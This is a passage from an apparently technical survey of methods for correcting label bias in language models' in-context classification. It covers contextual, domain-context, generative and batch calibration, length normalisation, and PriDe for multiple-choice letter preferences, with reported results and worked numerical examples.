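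The gains were smaller where the model had to produce the answer itself. Completing facts like "Obama was born in" has no short list of label words, so Zhao and colleagues corrected the probabilities of all of the roughly 50,000 tokens for the first position in the answer, using "N/A was born in" as the empty input. The large model improved from 23.5% to 30.1% without examples, but didn't improve with four or eight examples. On extraction tasks, such as finding the departure day in a request for a flight, changes ranged from a gain of 23 points (2.7 billion parameters, one example) to a loss of 2 points (13 billion parameters, one example).

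The correction improved the accuracy of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on all six classification datasets when the prompt had four or eight examples. Without examples, it lowered accuracy on three of them. On CB, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 17.9%, while guessing at random among the three labels would give about 33%.

Zhao and colleagues compared the estimate with the best possible bias term on AGNews, using the correct answers in the validation set to find the best factor for each label. Contextual calibration came close to the same accuracy without using those answers. This is encouraging, but they made the comparison on only one dataset.

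### The choice of empty input

The accuracy of the corrected predictions depends on which meaningless string is used to estimate the bias, which suggests that strings such as "N/A" are not entirely free of content. Zhao and colleagues tried nine alternatives, including the three-input average, and all of them improved accuracy on both datasets, but the best and worst differed by about ten points. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, accuracy rose from 66.5% without correction to between 69.1% with "the" and 79.4% with "the man." On AGNews, it rose from 48.5% to between 57.3% with "abc" and 66.5% with the average. Zhao and colleagues chose the average because it did best on AGNews, and they needed labelled data to make that comparison.

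Fei and colleagues found a bias in "N/A" itself. After they used "N/A" to correct GPT-J's label probabilities on three sentiment datasets, its predictions leaned slightly towards "positive", and a longer string of "N/A"s increased the lean. Dividing by an estimate that is too low for "positive" produces this lean, so GPT-J apparently treated "N/A" as mildly negative. Strings of random English words of the same length did not have this effect.

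Fei and colleagues' method, domain-context calibration, estimates the bias using random words from the task's own texts. They pool the words of the unlabelled inputs, randomly draw as many as an average input contains, and record the model's label probabilities for the resulting string. They repeat this 20 times, average the results, and divide the label probabilities for each real input by that average. Because the words come from the task, the estimate includes the effect of its vocabulary. For instance, random words from hateful and harmless tweets led GPT-J to give "hate" a probability of 0.95. With this estimate, a tweet counts as hateful only if the model gives "hate" a probability above 0.95.

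The table gives average macro-F1 scores on three sets of tweets, labelled for hate, irony and offensive language. Macro-F1 scores each class separately and then averages the results, so rare and common classes count equally.

| Model and number of examples | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Random words from the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
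| GPT-3, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Fei and colleagues chose these datasets because vocabulary affects them strongly, so the differences are larger than usual. Still, correcting with "N/A" made three of the four results worse. The "N/A" estimate includes the effects of the prompt and the label words, but not of the tweets' vocabulary. Using random words requires some texts from the task, though about 50 unlabelled ones were enough for a stable estimate.

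Holtzman and colleagues needed a different empty input, because they worked with multiple-choice questions whose options change each time. One question asks for the more plausible ending to "The bar closed because": "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They divide the probability of each ending by its probability after a short domain phrase, here the word "because" alone:

$$\frac{P(y \mid \text{The bar closed because})}{P(y \mid \text{because})}$$

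The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more likely an ending becomes when the model is given the question. GPT-3 assigned "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", but "it was 3 AM" had the higher ratio. Holtzman and colleagues kept the word "because" since their estimates varied widely when they gave the model no context.

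With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy on the easier science questions of ARC Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%, and smaller GPT-3 models also lost accuracy there. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases that are likely even without the question, for example that clouds form when "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air". An answer's prior probability is therefore evidence that it is correct in ARC Easy, and the division discards this evidence.

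They also report higher accuracy than contextual calibration on four of five classification datasets with this model. This is weak evidence about which empty input is better, because they took the contextual calibration results from Zhao and colleagues' paper and used different prompts for their own. Without correction, GPT-3 scored 75.4% on AGNews in one study and 43.9% in the other.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* has the language model write the inputs. After the solved examples, the prompt continues with "Review:", and the model writes a review up to the end of the line. The program then adds "Sentiment:" and records the label probabilities. One repeats this 100 times and averages:

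$$\pi_m(y) = \sum_x P_m(x)\, q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} q(y \mid x_i)$$

Here $P_m(x)$ is the probability that the model writes input $x$, and $x_1$ to $x_{100}$ are the inputs it wrote. The sum equals the implied class share $\pi_m(y)$ exactly, while an average over real reviews only approximates it. In one example, the prompt contained two positive reviews. The model then wrote lines such as "pretty darn good.", and the implied share of "positive" was 0.96.

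Across 12 datasets and 12 models, generative calibration generally did better than contextual calibration and random words. With four examples, the corrected GPT2-XL reached an average macro-F1 of 0.64, while an uncorrected model 20 times its size reached 0.57. On AGNews, the standard deviation of GPT2-XL's score across different choices of examples was 0.25 before correction, 0.10 after contextual calibration and 0.03 after generative calibration. Generative calibration has the best theoretical justification of the four methods, but it takes the most computation because it needs 100 generated texts for every prompt.

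*Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024) changes the model instead of its output. GPT-4 wrote inputs without content, such as "This is an example sentence.", and RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, was trained to give all labels equal probability on them. The training adjusts only the constants that the network's layers add, which are about 0.1% of its parameters. Without examples, this raised accuracy on AGNews from 47.0% to 54.5%, about the same as correcting the output (54.3%). On DBPedia it raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8%, whereas correcting the output lowered it to 54.1%.

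He and colleagues stopped training after one batch of inputs, because longer training made performance unstable and eventually worse. A model can satisfy the training objective perfectly by giving all labels equal probability for every text, empty or not. Equal label probabilities for "N/A" are therefore useful only as a sign that the bias is gone.

### Labels of several tokens

Zhao and colleagues scored only the first token of each label, so "very positive" and "very negative" would count as the same answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a label scores the whole label, but it favours short labels because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) call this label-length bias in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*.

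Dividing by the whole label's probability on an input without content can create the opposite bias, in favor of long labels. Suppose each token of a label is 10% more likely after a real text than after "N/A", for reasons unrelated to its meaning. This inflates the ratio by a factor of 1.2 for a label of 2 tokens and about 300 for a label of 60 tokens.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense demonstrate this with a sentence praising a product that had changed the writer's life. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave "positive" a probability of 86% and the correct label, "very positive", 13%. They then added the opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities* as an absurd extra label. Dividing by the whole-label probabilities gave that label 99%.

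Their remedy is to take the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities before dividing. For a label of $n_y$ tokens and a single empty input, the score is

$$s(y \mid x) = \left(\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid \varnothing)}\right)^{1/n_y}$$

In the example, "very positive" now gets 81% and the Dickens sentence 4%. Both steps are necessary, because the geometric mean alone favours labels with predictable endings, such as "Business & Finance", where "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". The ending is just as predictable when the input is empty, so the division cancels this advantage.

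This method, normalised contextual calibration, makes a correction that the product model cannot express if the labels differ in length. A bias term can only add a constant to a label's log probability, but this method divides each label's change in log probability by its number of tokens. The slope is therefore 1 for a one-token label and 1/3 for a three-token label.

The table gives macro-F1 for Llama 3.1 8B with five examples in the prompt. Banking77 sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 classes, whose labels average three to four tokens.

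| Dataset | Uncorrected | Whole-label division | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 labels | 83.8 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5, 5 labels | 42.3 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| Banking77, 77 labels | 37.8 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| Average of eight datasets | 54.2 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

The whole-label division is Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's extension of contextual calibration, so its failure does not contradict the earlier results on short labels. Normalisation also raised the 70-billion-parameter version's average score from 56.5 to 64.5, but it lowered both versions' scores on AG News and SST-5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that little bias was left to correct on these two datasets because the five examples already showed the model nearly every label. Their results without examples mostly fit this explanation, since the correction raised scores on SST-5 for all five models they tested and on AG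 News for three.

With the other variants also normalised for length, random words from the task scored 65.6 on average on Llama 3.1 8B, simple contentless strings 63.5, and generated inputs 62.1. Generative calibration did not keep its lead here, and the choice of contentless input affected the scores far less than the treatment of length.

It is unclear why whole-label division failed so badly in this study, since Holtzman and colleagues used it successfully. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, it raised GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%, whereas in this study Llama's macro-F1 fell from 55.7 to 34.7. The empty inputs may be the reason. Holtzman and colleagues used "? the answer is:", which an ordinary answer can follow naturally, while this study used the question "N/A", which hardly any real answer fits. Dividing by the resulting tiny probabilities magnifies small errors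 in them. But the models and prompts also differed.

### Pairs of texts

Some tasks concern the relation between two texts. In QNLI, the texts are a question and a sentence, and the label is "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer. An empty input for this task has "N/A" in both places, so its two texts are identical. A model that answers "entailment" here is responding to that match, which is a real feature of the input, so an even split is no longer the right answer. If the model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 on the empty input, the correction divides the odds of that label by 9 for every real pair, and a pair with an observed "entailment" probability of 0.85 changes to "not entailment".

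Zhou and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of a model Google released in 2023. Correcting with "N/A" lowered accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Correcting with random words from the task lowered it less, to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental connections between the random words in the two places.

Matching texts may not be the whole cause of the loss. On QNLI, both corrections raised the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L, from 64.7% to 69.7% with "N/A" and to 69.0% with random words. The task in MRPC is to recognise paraphrases, so two identical texts should be the clearest case, yet "N/A" raised the accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 66.4% to 70.4%. Zhou and colleagues also report that the predictions on QNLI leaned towards "entailment" after the correction. If the estimate for "entailment" had been too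 high, dividing by it would have pushed the predictions away from that label.

Contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 62.4% over all 13 tasks in the study, most of which involve pairs of texts, but raised PaLM 2-L's from 75.2% to 77.8%. Bhatt and Ivanova also found losses on four-option questions. The model's answer to "N/A" doesn't indicate whether the correction will help or harm, so finding out requires at least a few labelled samples. Zhou and colleagues' own method, batch calibration, averages over real pairs instead of using artificial ones.

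### Unequal classes

The correct label probabilities can be unequal even for a truly empty input. If four in five reviews are positive, someone who has to guess a review's label without seeing it should give "Positive" a probability of 0.8. A classifier that does the same on "N/A" is exactly right, but contextual calibration treats this as a bias of 4 to 1. If the classifier then correctly gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, the correction lowers it to 0.37, and the review is labeled "Negative", which is more likely to be wrong than right. The same happens to every review whose true probability of being positive is between 0.5 and 0.8.

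If an empty input is equally likely in every class, the model's answer to it is the implied class share $\pi_m(y)$. The full correction from Bayes' rule divides by this share and multiplies by the true share $\pi(y)$. For the review above, dividing the odds by 4 and multiplying them by 4 restores the 0.7. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* includes the true share in its derivation but drops it in the experiments, on the ground that a few examples are not enough to estimate it. The paper lists this omission as its main limitation and acknowledges that real classes are often unequal.

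Leaving out the true shares can be reasonable. The higher cut-off of 0.8 gives the best average of the accuracies on positive and negative reviews, which may matter more when the rare class is the important one, as with a disease. But it doesn't minimize the total number of errors. This difference is often hard to see in published results, because several of the standard datasets have equal classes and three of these studies report macro-F1, which gives rare classes extra weight.

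The examples in the prompt can also be evidence of how common each class is. If someone draws four reviews at random and three are positive, a reasonable first estimate of the share of positive reviews is about two thirds. Some of what Zhao and colleagues call majority-label bias would then be a justified inference. It was an error in their experiments on SST-2 because that dataset is balanced, which one could not tell from the four examples alone.

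Anyone who knows the true share of each class can multiply by it after the division. Otherwise, one has to estimate the shares from other data, because contentless inputs contain no information about how common each class is. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* tried two established methods that combine the model's generated texts with the unlabelled test inputs. The methods gave plausible shares in only a few runs and did especially badly on datasets with many labels, such as DBPedia.

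## Estimating the bias from unlabelled inputs

Contentless inputs fail when they are too unlike the texts the model has to classify. One alternative is to estimate the bias from those texts, without labels. Unlabelled reviews contain the task's vocabulary, and unlabelled pairs of texts are related in the ways the task involves. But nobody knows what an unbiased model would answer for any one of them. Batch calibration therefore assumes that the unbiased answers balance out over many inputs. PriDe, a method for multiple-choice questions, instead shows the model the same question with its options in different orders.

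### Averaging over a batch

Zhou and colleagues run the model on a batch of $M$ unlabelled inputs, average each label's score over the batch, and subtract that average from the label's score on each input. If $s(y \mid x)$ is the score of label $y$ on input $x$, then

$$\bar{s}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(y \mid x_i), \qquad s_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid x) = s(y \mid x) - \bar{s}(y)$$

The prediction is the label with the highest corrected score. The batch can be the inputs that need labels, so the method takes no extra runs of the model. It needs more than one input, because in a batch of one the average equals the input's own scores, and every label's corrected score is zero.

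If inputs arrive a few at a time, one can keep a running estimate $r_n(y)$ and update it with the average of each new batch:

$$r_{n+1}(y) = \frac{n}{n+1}\, r_n(y) + \frac{1}{n+1}\, \bar{s}_{n+1}(y)$$

For example, if the score for "Positive" averages 0.70 over the first four batches and 0.60 in the fifth, the estimate moves from 0.70 to 0.68. The first inputs get a rougher correction than later ones, so the label of a borderline review can depend on when it arrives.

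The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every label the same average probability over the batch, so it treats any difference between these averages as bias.

### Rotated and shifted boundaries

Zhou and colleagues say that this subtraction shifts the boundary between two labels, while the division in contextual calibration rotates it. But that contrast depends on plotting the labels' probabilities, $q_0$ and $q_1$, rather than their logarithms. On logarithmic axes, the rotated boundary, $q_0 = \alpha q_1$, becomes $\log q_0 = \log q_1 + \log \alpha$, which is also a shift.

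The paper variously calls its scores logits, probabilities and log-probabilities. It describes the correction as a shift of the log-probabilities, and Guo and Yuan read it that way, as do Bhatt and Ivanova. On this reading, batch calibration divides by a bias term, as contextual calibration does, and the two methods differ only in the inputs they use to estimate it.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

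The choice of scores still matters, because averaging probabilities and averaging their logarithms give different estimates. In the earlier example of warm and cool reviews, with a true bias of 3 to 1 towards "Positive", the two averages are:

| Quantity averaged | Warm | Cool | Average | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Positive" | 0.923 | 0.429 | 0.676 | 2.08 to 1 |
| Log-odds of "Positive" | 2.48 | −0.29 | 1.10 | 3 to 1 |

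The first estimate is 0.676 divided by 0.324, and the second is the exponential of 1.10, which is about 3. The difference can change a label. For a review with an observed probability of 0.70, dividing the odds by 2.08 gives a corrected probability of 0.53, while dividing them by 3 gives 0.44.

The average probability underestimates the bias because probabilities cannot exceed one. The same factor of 3 raises the cool reviews from 0.2 to 0.429 but the warm ones only from 0.8 to 0.923, as there is little room left above 0.8. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the bias moves both kinds of review by the same 1.10 and moves their average by 1.10 as well. For any batch, the product model gives

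$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\log\frac{q(y_1 \mid x_i)}{q(y_2 \mid x_i)} = \log\frac{b(y_1)}{b(y_2)} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\log\frac{p(y_1 \mid x_i)}{p(y_2 \mid x_i)}$$

The mean log-odds is therefore an exact estimate of the bias when the last term is zero. This happens when the unbiased log-odds sum to zero over the batch, as 1.39 and −1.39 do in the example.

Equal classes do not guarantee that the unbiased log-odds average zero. Suppose one third of the reviews are positive with probability 0.9 and the other two thirds with probability 0.3. Half of all reviews are still positive, but the unbiased log-odds average 0.17. If the true bias is again 3 to 1, the mean log-odds gives an estimate of 3.55 to 1 and the mean probability gives 2.29 to 1. Very confident answers can also distort the mean log-odds. A review with a probability of 0.9999 has log-odds of 9.2, as much as six or seven reviews at 0.8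 combined. Prior matching, covered in the next section, avoids both errors by searching for the bias term that makes the corrected probabilities average to an even split.

### How well batch calibration works

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks, most of which involve judging the relation between two texts. The prompts contained one solved example per class, and the batch was the whole test set. The table gives the average accuracy over the 13 tasks.

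| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| "N/A" and similar inputs | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Random words from the task | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Prototypical calibration | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Prototypical calibration also uses unlabelled inputs, but it fits a cluster to the scores of each class and draws a curved boundary between the clusters. This makes it more flexible than a bias term but less stable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it lowered the larger model's accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across different choices of prompt examples.

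Batch calibration helped most on the text-pair tasks where contentless inputs had worked poorly. It raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy on QNLI from 64.7% to 87.9%, compared with 69.7% using "N/A". No task got worse on the smaller model. Batch calibration also made the choice of label words matter less. On RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another, Zhou and colleagues tried ten pairs of label words, some of them emoji. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 81.2% before the correction, and afterwards nine of the ten pairs reached at least 78%.

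The gains were much smaller without examples in the prompt. In a single run, PaLM 2-S improved from 63.0% to 64.1% on average. Much of the bias that batch calibration removes may therefore come from the examples.

Guo and Yuan's experiments help explain why real inputs work better than contentless ones. They compared several corrections on the 45 cases in which a model gave nearly every film review or safety question the same label word. Subtracting the mean log-odds restored the balance between the words in all 45 cases and restored accuracy in 36. Correcting with "N/A" and similar inputs restored accuracy in only 16, as did correcting with random words from the task. The log-odds on contentless inputs had the right sign but were often too small. In 18 of the 38 most severe cases, they were less than 55% of the average log-odds on real inputs, and the "N/A" correction restored accuracy in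 none of those 18. The shortfall can grow with the number of examples. On film reviews, the "N/A" correction kept LLaDA's answers roughly balanced with up to 16 examples, but with 24 the model again answered "positive" every time.

Bhatt and Ivanova's results on two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were more mixed. On bAbI, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, batch calibration raised the base version's accuracy from 59.0% to 85.5%, whereas correcting with "N/A" raised it to 70.8%. But on SNLI, where the model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, "N/A" raised accuracy by 11.7 points and batch calibration by 4.3. On questions with four options, "N/A" lowered the base version's accuracy by about ten points or more, while batch calibration changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. There was little bias to remove on those questions. Batch calibration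 slightly increased the base version's bias on three of the four sets, by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas "N/A" increased it by 0.26 to 0.41 on all four.

### Unequal classes and small batches

Both later studies used data with equally common classes, which favours batch calibration. When the classes are unequal, the method introduces a bias. Suppose three quarters of the reviews are positive, and an unbiased model's log-odds for "Positive" average 0.69. The correction then divides the odds of "Positive" by 2. This lowers a correct probability of 0.6 to 0.43, so the review gets the wrong label.

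This may be why PaLM 2-L lost about three points on each of two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, where roughly two thirds of the pairs belong to one class. Whether the correction does harm when classes are unequal depends on how large the original bias was. Both outcomes occurred on CB, which has three classes, one of them rare. With one example per class, PaLM 2-S was so biased that batch calibration still raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 78.2%. Without examples, the correction lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 67.9%. The test set has only 56 cases, but a drop of ten correct answers is hard to attribute to chance.

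Zhou and colleagues report that about 10 unlabelled inputs are enough for strong performance, while prototypical calibration needs more than 500 before its results stabilise. This is surprising at first, because a small batch is often unbalanced even if the full dataset is not. In a random batch of ten reviews from a dataset that is half warm and half cool, at least seven are of the same kind about a third of the time. With seven warm and three cool reviews, the bias estimated from the mean log-odds is 5.2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

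That error in the bias term is large, but it often has little effect on the predictions. It moves the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.84, and the warm reviews, at 0.923, stay above it. Only reviews between the two cut-offs change label. Ten inputs can therefore be enough for good accuracy when most inputs are far from the boundary, but not for accurate probabilities. The batch also has to resemble a random sample. If a website collects reviews film by film, ten reviews of a popular film may all be positive, and batch calibration would then label the less enthusiastic ones negative.

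### Letter preferences in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions allow a different approach, because the letters A to D mean nothing by themselves. Models are nonetheless biased towards some letters. Zheng and colleagues moved the correct option to the same letter throughout MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The 30-billion-parameter Llama model answered 68.2% of questions correctly when the correct option was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy was highest at C (74.2%) and lowest at D (60.9%).

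Counting how often a model picks each letter does not reliably measure this preference, because the correct answers may be unevenly distributed across the letters. Zheng and colleagues instead compute each letter's recall, which is the percentage of questions the model gets right when the correct option is at that letter. Their measure of bias, RStd, is the standard deviation of these recalls. It is 0 if the model does equally well wherever the correct option is. For the Llama model on MMLU, it was 8.5 points.

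RStd requires the correct answers, although the correction does not. RStd also misses preferences that cancel out. If a model favours A in history and D in physics, the recalls can be equal even though reordering the options changes many answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that earlier measures don't adequately capture this sensitivity to order, and proposes a measure that compares a model's answers across all orders of the options without using the correct answers.

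A model that favors A could be favoring the letter or whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by changing the format. When they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be called C, GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd on MMLU barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out the chosen option, RStd fell to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main cause for this model, but some other models still favored certain positions after the letters were removed. Removing the letters is a poor remedy because it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, averaged over 20 models.

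### Reordering the options

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", leaves the letters in place and estimates their bias. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is the product of a bias for that letter and a probability for the content that stands next to it. Suppose a question $x$ has $n$ options, and the model sees them in $n$ different orders. If $o_k(\ell)$ is the content at letter $\ell$ in order $k$, then

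$$q_k(\ell \mid x) = \frac{b(\ell \mid x)\; p(o_k(\ell) \mid x)}{Z_k(x)}$$

Writing $b$ and $p$ without the subscript $k$ assumes that the probability of an option's content does not depend on how the options are arranged, and that the bias for a letter does not depend on which content it labels. The bias may still differ from question to question. It includes the effect of position as well as of the letter itself, because A always comes first.

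The orders are cyclic: ABCD, then BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each content therefore appears at each letter exactly once. Taking logarithms and summing over the orders gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log q_k(\ell \mid x) = n\log b(\ell \mid x) + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(o_k(\ell) \mid x) - \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log Z_k(x)$$

The middle sum runs over all $n$ contents, whichever letter one looks at. For A it may add them up in a different sequence than for B, but the total is the same. The last sum does not involve the letter at all. Both are constants that drop out when one compares letters, which leaves

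$$b(\ell \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log q_k(\ell \mid x)\right)$$

The bias for a letter is thus proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities over the orders.

A question with two options shows how this relates to batch calibration. Suppose that, based on content alone, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, and that its bias favours the label A by 3 to 1. With Paris at A, the odds of A are 4 × 3, or 12 to 1. With Lyon at A, they are 1/4 × 3, or 3 to 4. These are the same odds as for the warm and cool reviews, and their geometric mean is again 3 to 1.

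For reviews, this result depended on each warm review having a cool counterpart in the batch. Here the swap produces the counterpart, because it turns odds of 4 to 1 for the content at A into odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds cancel for each question, so PriDe doesn't rely on the assumption that an unbiased model would use the letters equally over the dataset. If 60% of the correct answers happened to be A, batch calibration would count part of this as bias, while PriDe's estimate would stay the same.

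Reordering does not work with label words such as "Positive" and "Negative", because moving the word "Positive" to the negative class changes what it means. One would have to rename the classes A and B and explain the letters in the prompt. Reordering also cannot reveal a preference for certain contents, because the contents cancel out. A model that favours "Paris" because it is famous would favour it at every letter, and PriDe would count that preference as part of the unbiased answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes such a preference and applies the same product model to it, with one factor for how popular an option is and another for the probability it would have otherwise.

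### Results and transfer across subjects

Running every question in all $n$ orders would take $n$ model runs per question. PriDe does this only for a small random sample, usually 5% of the questions, and averages the resulting bias estimates to correct the rest. With four options, this takes an average of 1.15 model runs per question. The estimates hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues varied the sample from 2% to 20% of the questions.

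The tests covered 20 models, without examples in the prompt, on three benchmarks: MMLU, the harder science questions of ARC Challenge, and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. The table shows the average change from the uncorrected models, in percentage points. The second row is for an alternative that takes more computation: running each question with its options in every cyclic order and averaging each answer's probability across the orders.

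| Method | ARC, RStd | ARC, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, RStd | CommonsenseQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe with 5% of questions | −5.6 | +1.3 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| All cyclic orders | −8.6 | +5.7 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

On CommonsenseQA, PriDe roughly halved the average RStd, from 13.2 to 6.3. It helped less where the initial bias was small. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, it raised the RStd from 4.1 to 5.7.

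Accuracy rose much less than the bias fell. PriDe changed 11.8% of the 30-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on MMLU. Of these changes, 31% corrected a wrong answer, 25% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The model had usually had low confidence in the answers that changed, and the new answer was typically the option it had previously ranked second.

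Zheng and colleagues compare averaging over orders to combining several expert models, which can improve accuracy even without a bias. The larger gains from using all orders therefore do not mean that PriDe missed most of the bias. Averaging also flattens the probabilities. In the example with two options, Paris gets 0.923 in one order and 0.571 in the other, an average of 0.747, whereas dividing out the bias restores 0.8.

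A bias term estimated in one subject area also reduced the bias in others. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the four broad subject groups of MMLU and on ARC, again using 5% of the questions from the source area. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different, for instance from the humanities to ARC, and transfer was weaker with five examples in the prompt. They recommend re-estimating the bias when the subject is likely to change, which takes little computation.

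This seems to conflict with Bhatt and Ivanova, whose correction terms usually failed to transfer between datasets. But they judged success partly by the gain in accuracy, and on four-option questions correction often gave almost no gain to begin with. They also averaged over real questions without reordering the options, so their terms could include effects of the options' contents, which PriDe cancels out. Preferences for letters may also be more stable than the other biases that an average picks up.

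### Ordered scales

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neither PriDe nor contextual calibration removes sensitivity to the order of labels on a graded scale. Models rated film reviews from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", then rated them again with the numbering reversed in both the instructions and the solved examples. A model that depends only on the meaning of the labels would choose the same description for each review both times, and only its number would change.

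In the first experiment, reversing the scale changed some ratings for all ten commercial and open models, from 8.5% of 200 reviews for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. These runs always used the most probable answer. When Wang and colleagues let the models sample their answers at random, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings than repeating the same prompt for six of the ten models. For the other four, the effect could not be distinguished from random variation.

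They tested the corrections on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with five datasets of two to five classes:

| Correction | Ratings that changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | – |
| PriDe | 13.4% | +0.9 points |
| Contextual calibration | 16.0% | −2.9 points |

The results show no benefit, but they are not good evidence of harm, because neither increase in the share of changed ratings is large compared with its standard deviation (1.5 points for PriDe and 4.6 for contextual calibration).

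Wang and colleagues also did not test PriDe fully. They estimated the bias from ten inputs and used only the normal and the reversed scale. With two classes, these are the only possible orders. With five, "neutral" has the number 3 in both orders, so a preference for the number 3 can't be distinguished from a high probability of neutral reviews. Across the two orders, 1 and 5 each stand for both extreme classes, and 2 and 4 each stand for both moderate ones. The effect of the classes' contents therefore cancels only in comparisons between 1 and 5 and between 2 and 4.

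Using all cyclic orders would solve this in theory, but it would require scales such as 1 for "positive", 2 for "very positive" and 3 for "very negative". A model may well use a scrambled scale less accurately. The probability of each option's content would then depend on the arrangement, which would violate PriDe's first independence assumption.

Changing the task helped more than correcting the output. Wang and colleagues showed the model one labelled review from each class, asked which was closest to a new review, and took a majority vote over five such sets. On the three datasets with more than two classes, this reduced the share of changed ratings by 18.1 points and accuracy by only 0.7 points. The vote probably accounts for part of the improvement, since it evens out individual errors.

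## Estimating one bias for all inputs from labelled samples

Every method so far relies on an assumption instead of labels, usually that an unbiased model would use all labels equally. With labelled samples, one can instead compare the model's probabilities with the right answers. But if the bias is the same for every input, the standard way of fitting it uses only how often each label occurs, which limits how much the samples help.

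### The maximum-likelihood estimate

Suppose a calibration set contains $n$ inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the bias term that makes the corrected probabilities of these labels, multiplied together, as large as possible. The algebra is simpler with $\beta(y) = -\log b(y)$, the constant that the correction adds to the log-probability of label $y$. The corrected distribution is then

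$$p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta(y)}}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta(y')}}$$

This is a logistic regression with one free intercept $\beta(y)$ per label and $\log q$ as an offset, a term whose slope is fixed at 1. Only the differences between intercepts matter, so one can be set to 0.

Let $n_y$ be the number of samples with label $y$. The logarithm of the product to be maximised is

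$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{y} n_y\, \beta(y) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x_i)\, e^{\beta(y')}$$

The first sum does not contain $\beta$, so it does not affect where the maximum lies. The last sum depends on the inputs but not on their labels, so the labels affect the estimate only through the counts $n_y$ in the middle sum.

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each intercept is zero. That derivative is $n_y - \sum_i p_\beta(y \mid x_i)$, which gives

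$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_\beta(y \mid x_i) = \frac{n_y}{n}$$

The fit sets the bias term so that each label's average corrected probability equals that label's share of the sample. Estienne and colleagues derive this condition for language models. The condition has exactly one solution if every label occurs in the sample. If a label is missing, the fit pushes its corrected probability to zero.

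A sample contains equal numbers of the earlier warm and cool reviews, which have observed odds of "Positive" of 12 to 1 and 3 to 4. Half of the sample is positive. Dividing the odds by 2 gives corrected probabilities of 0.857 and 0.273, whose average of 0.565 is too high. Dividing by 4 gives 0.75 and 0.158, whose average of 0.454 is too low. Dividing by 3 gives 0.8 and 0.2, whose average of 0.5 matches the share of positive reviews.

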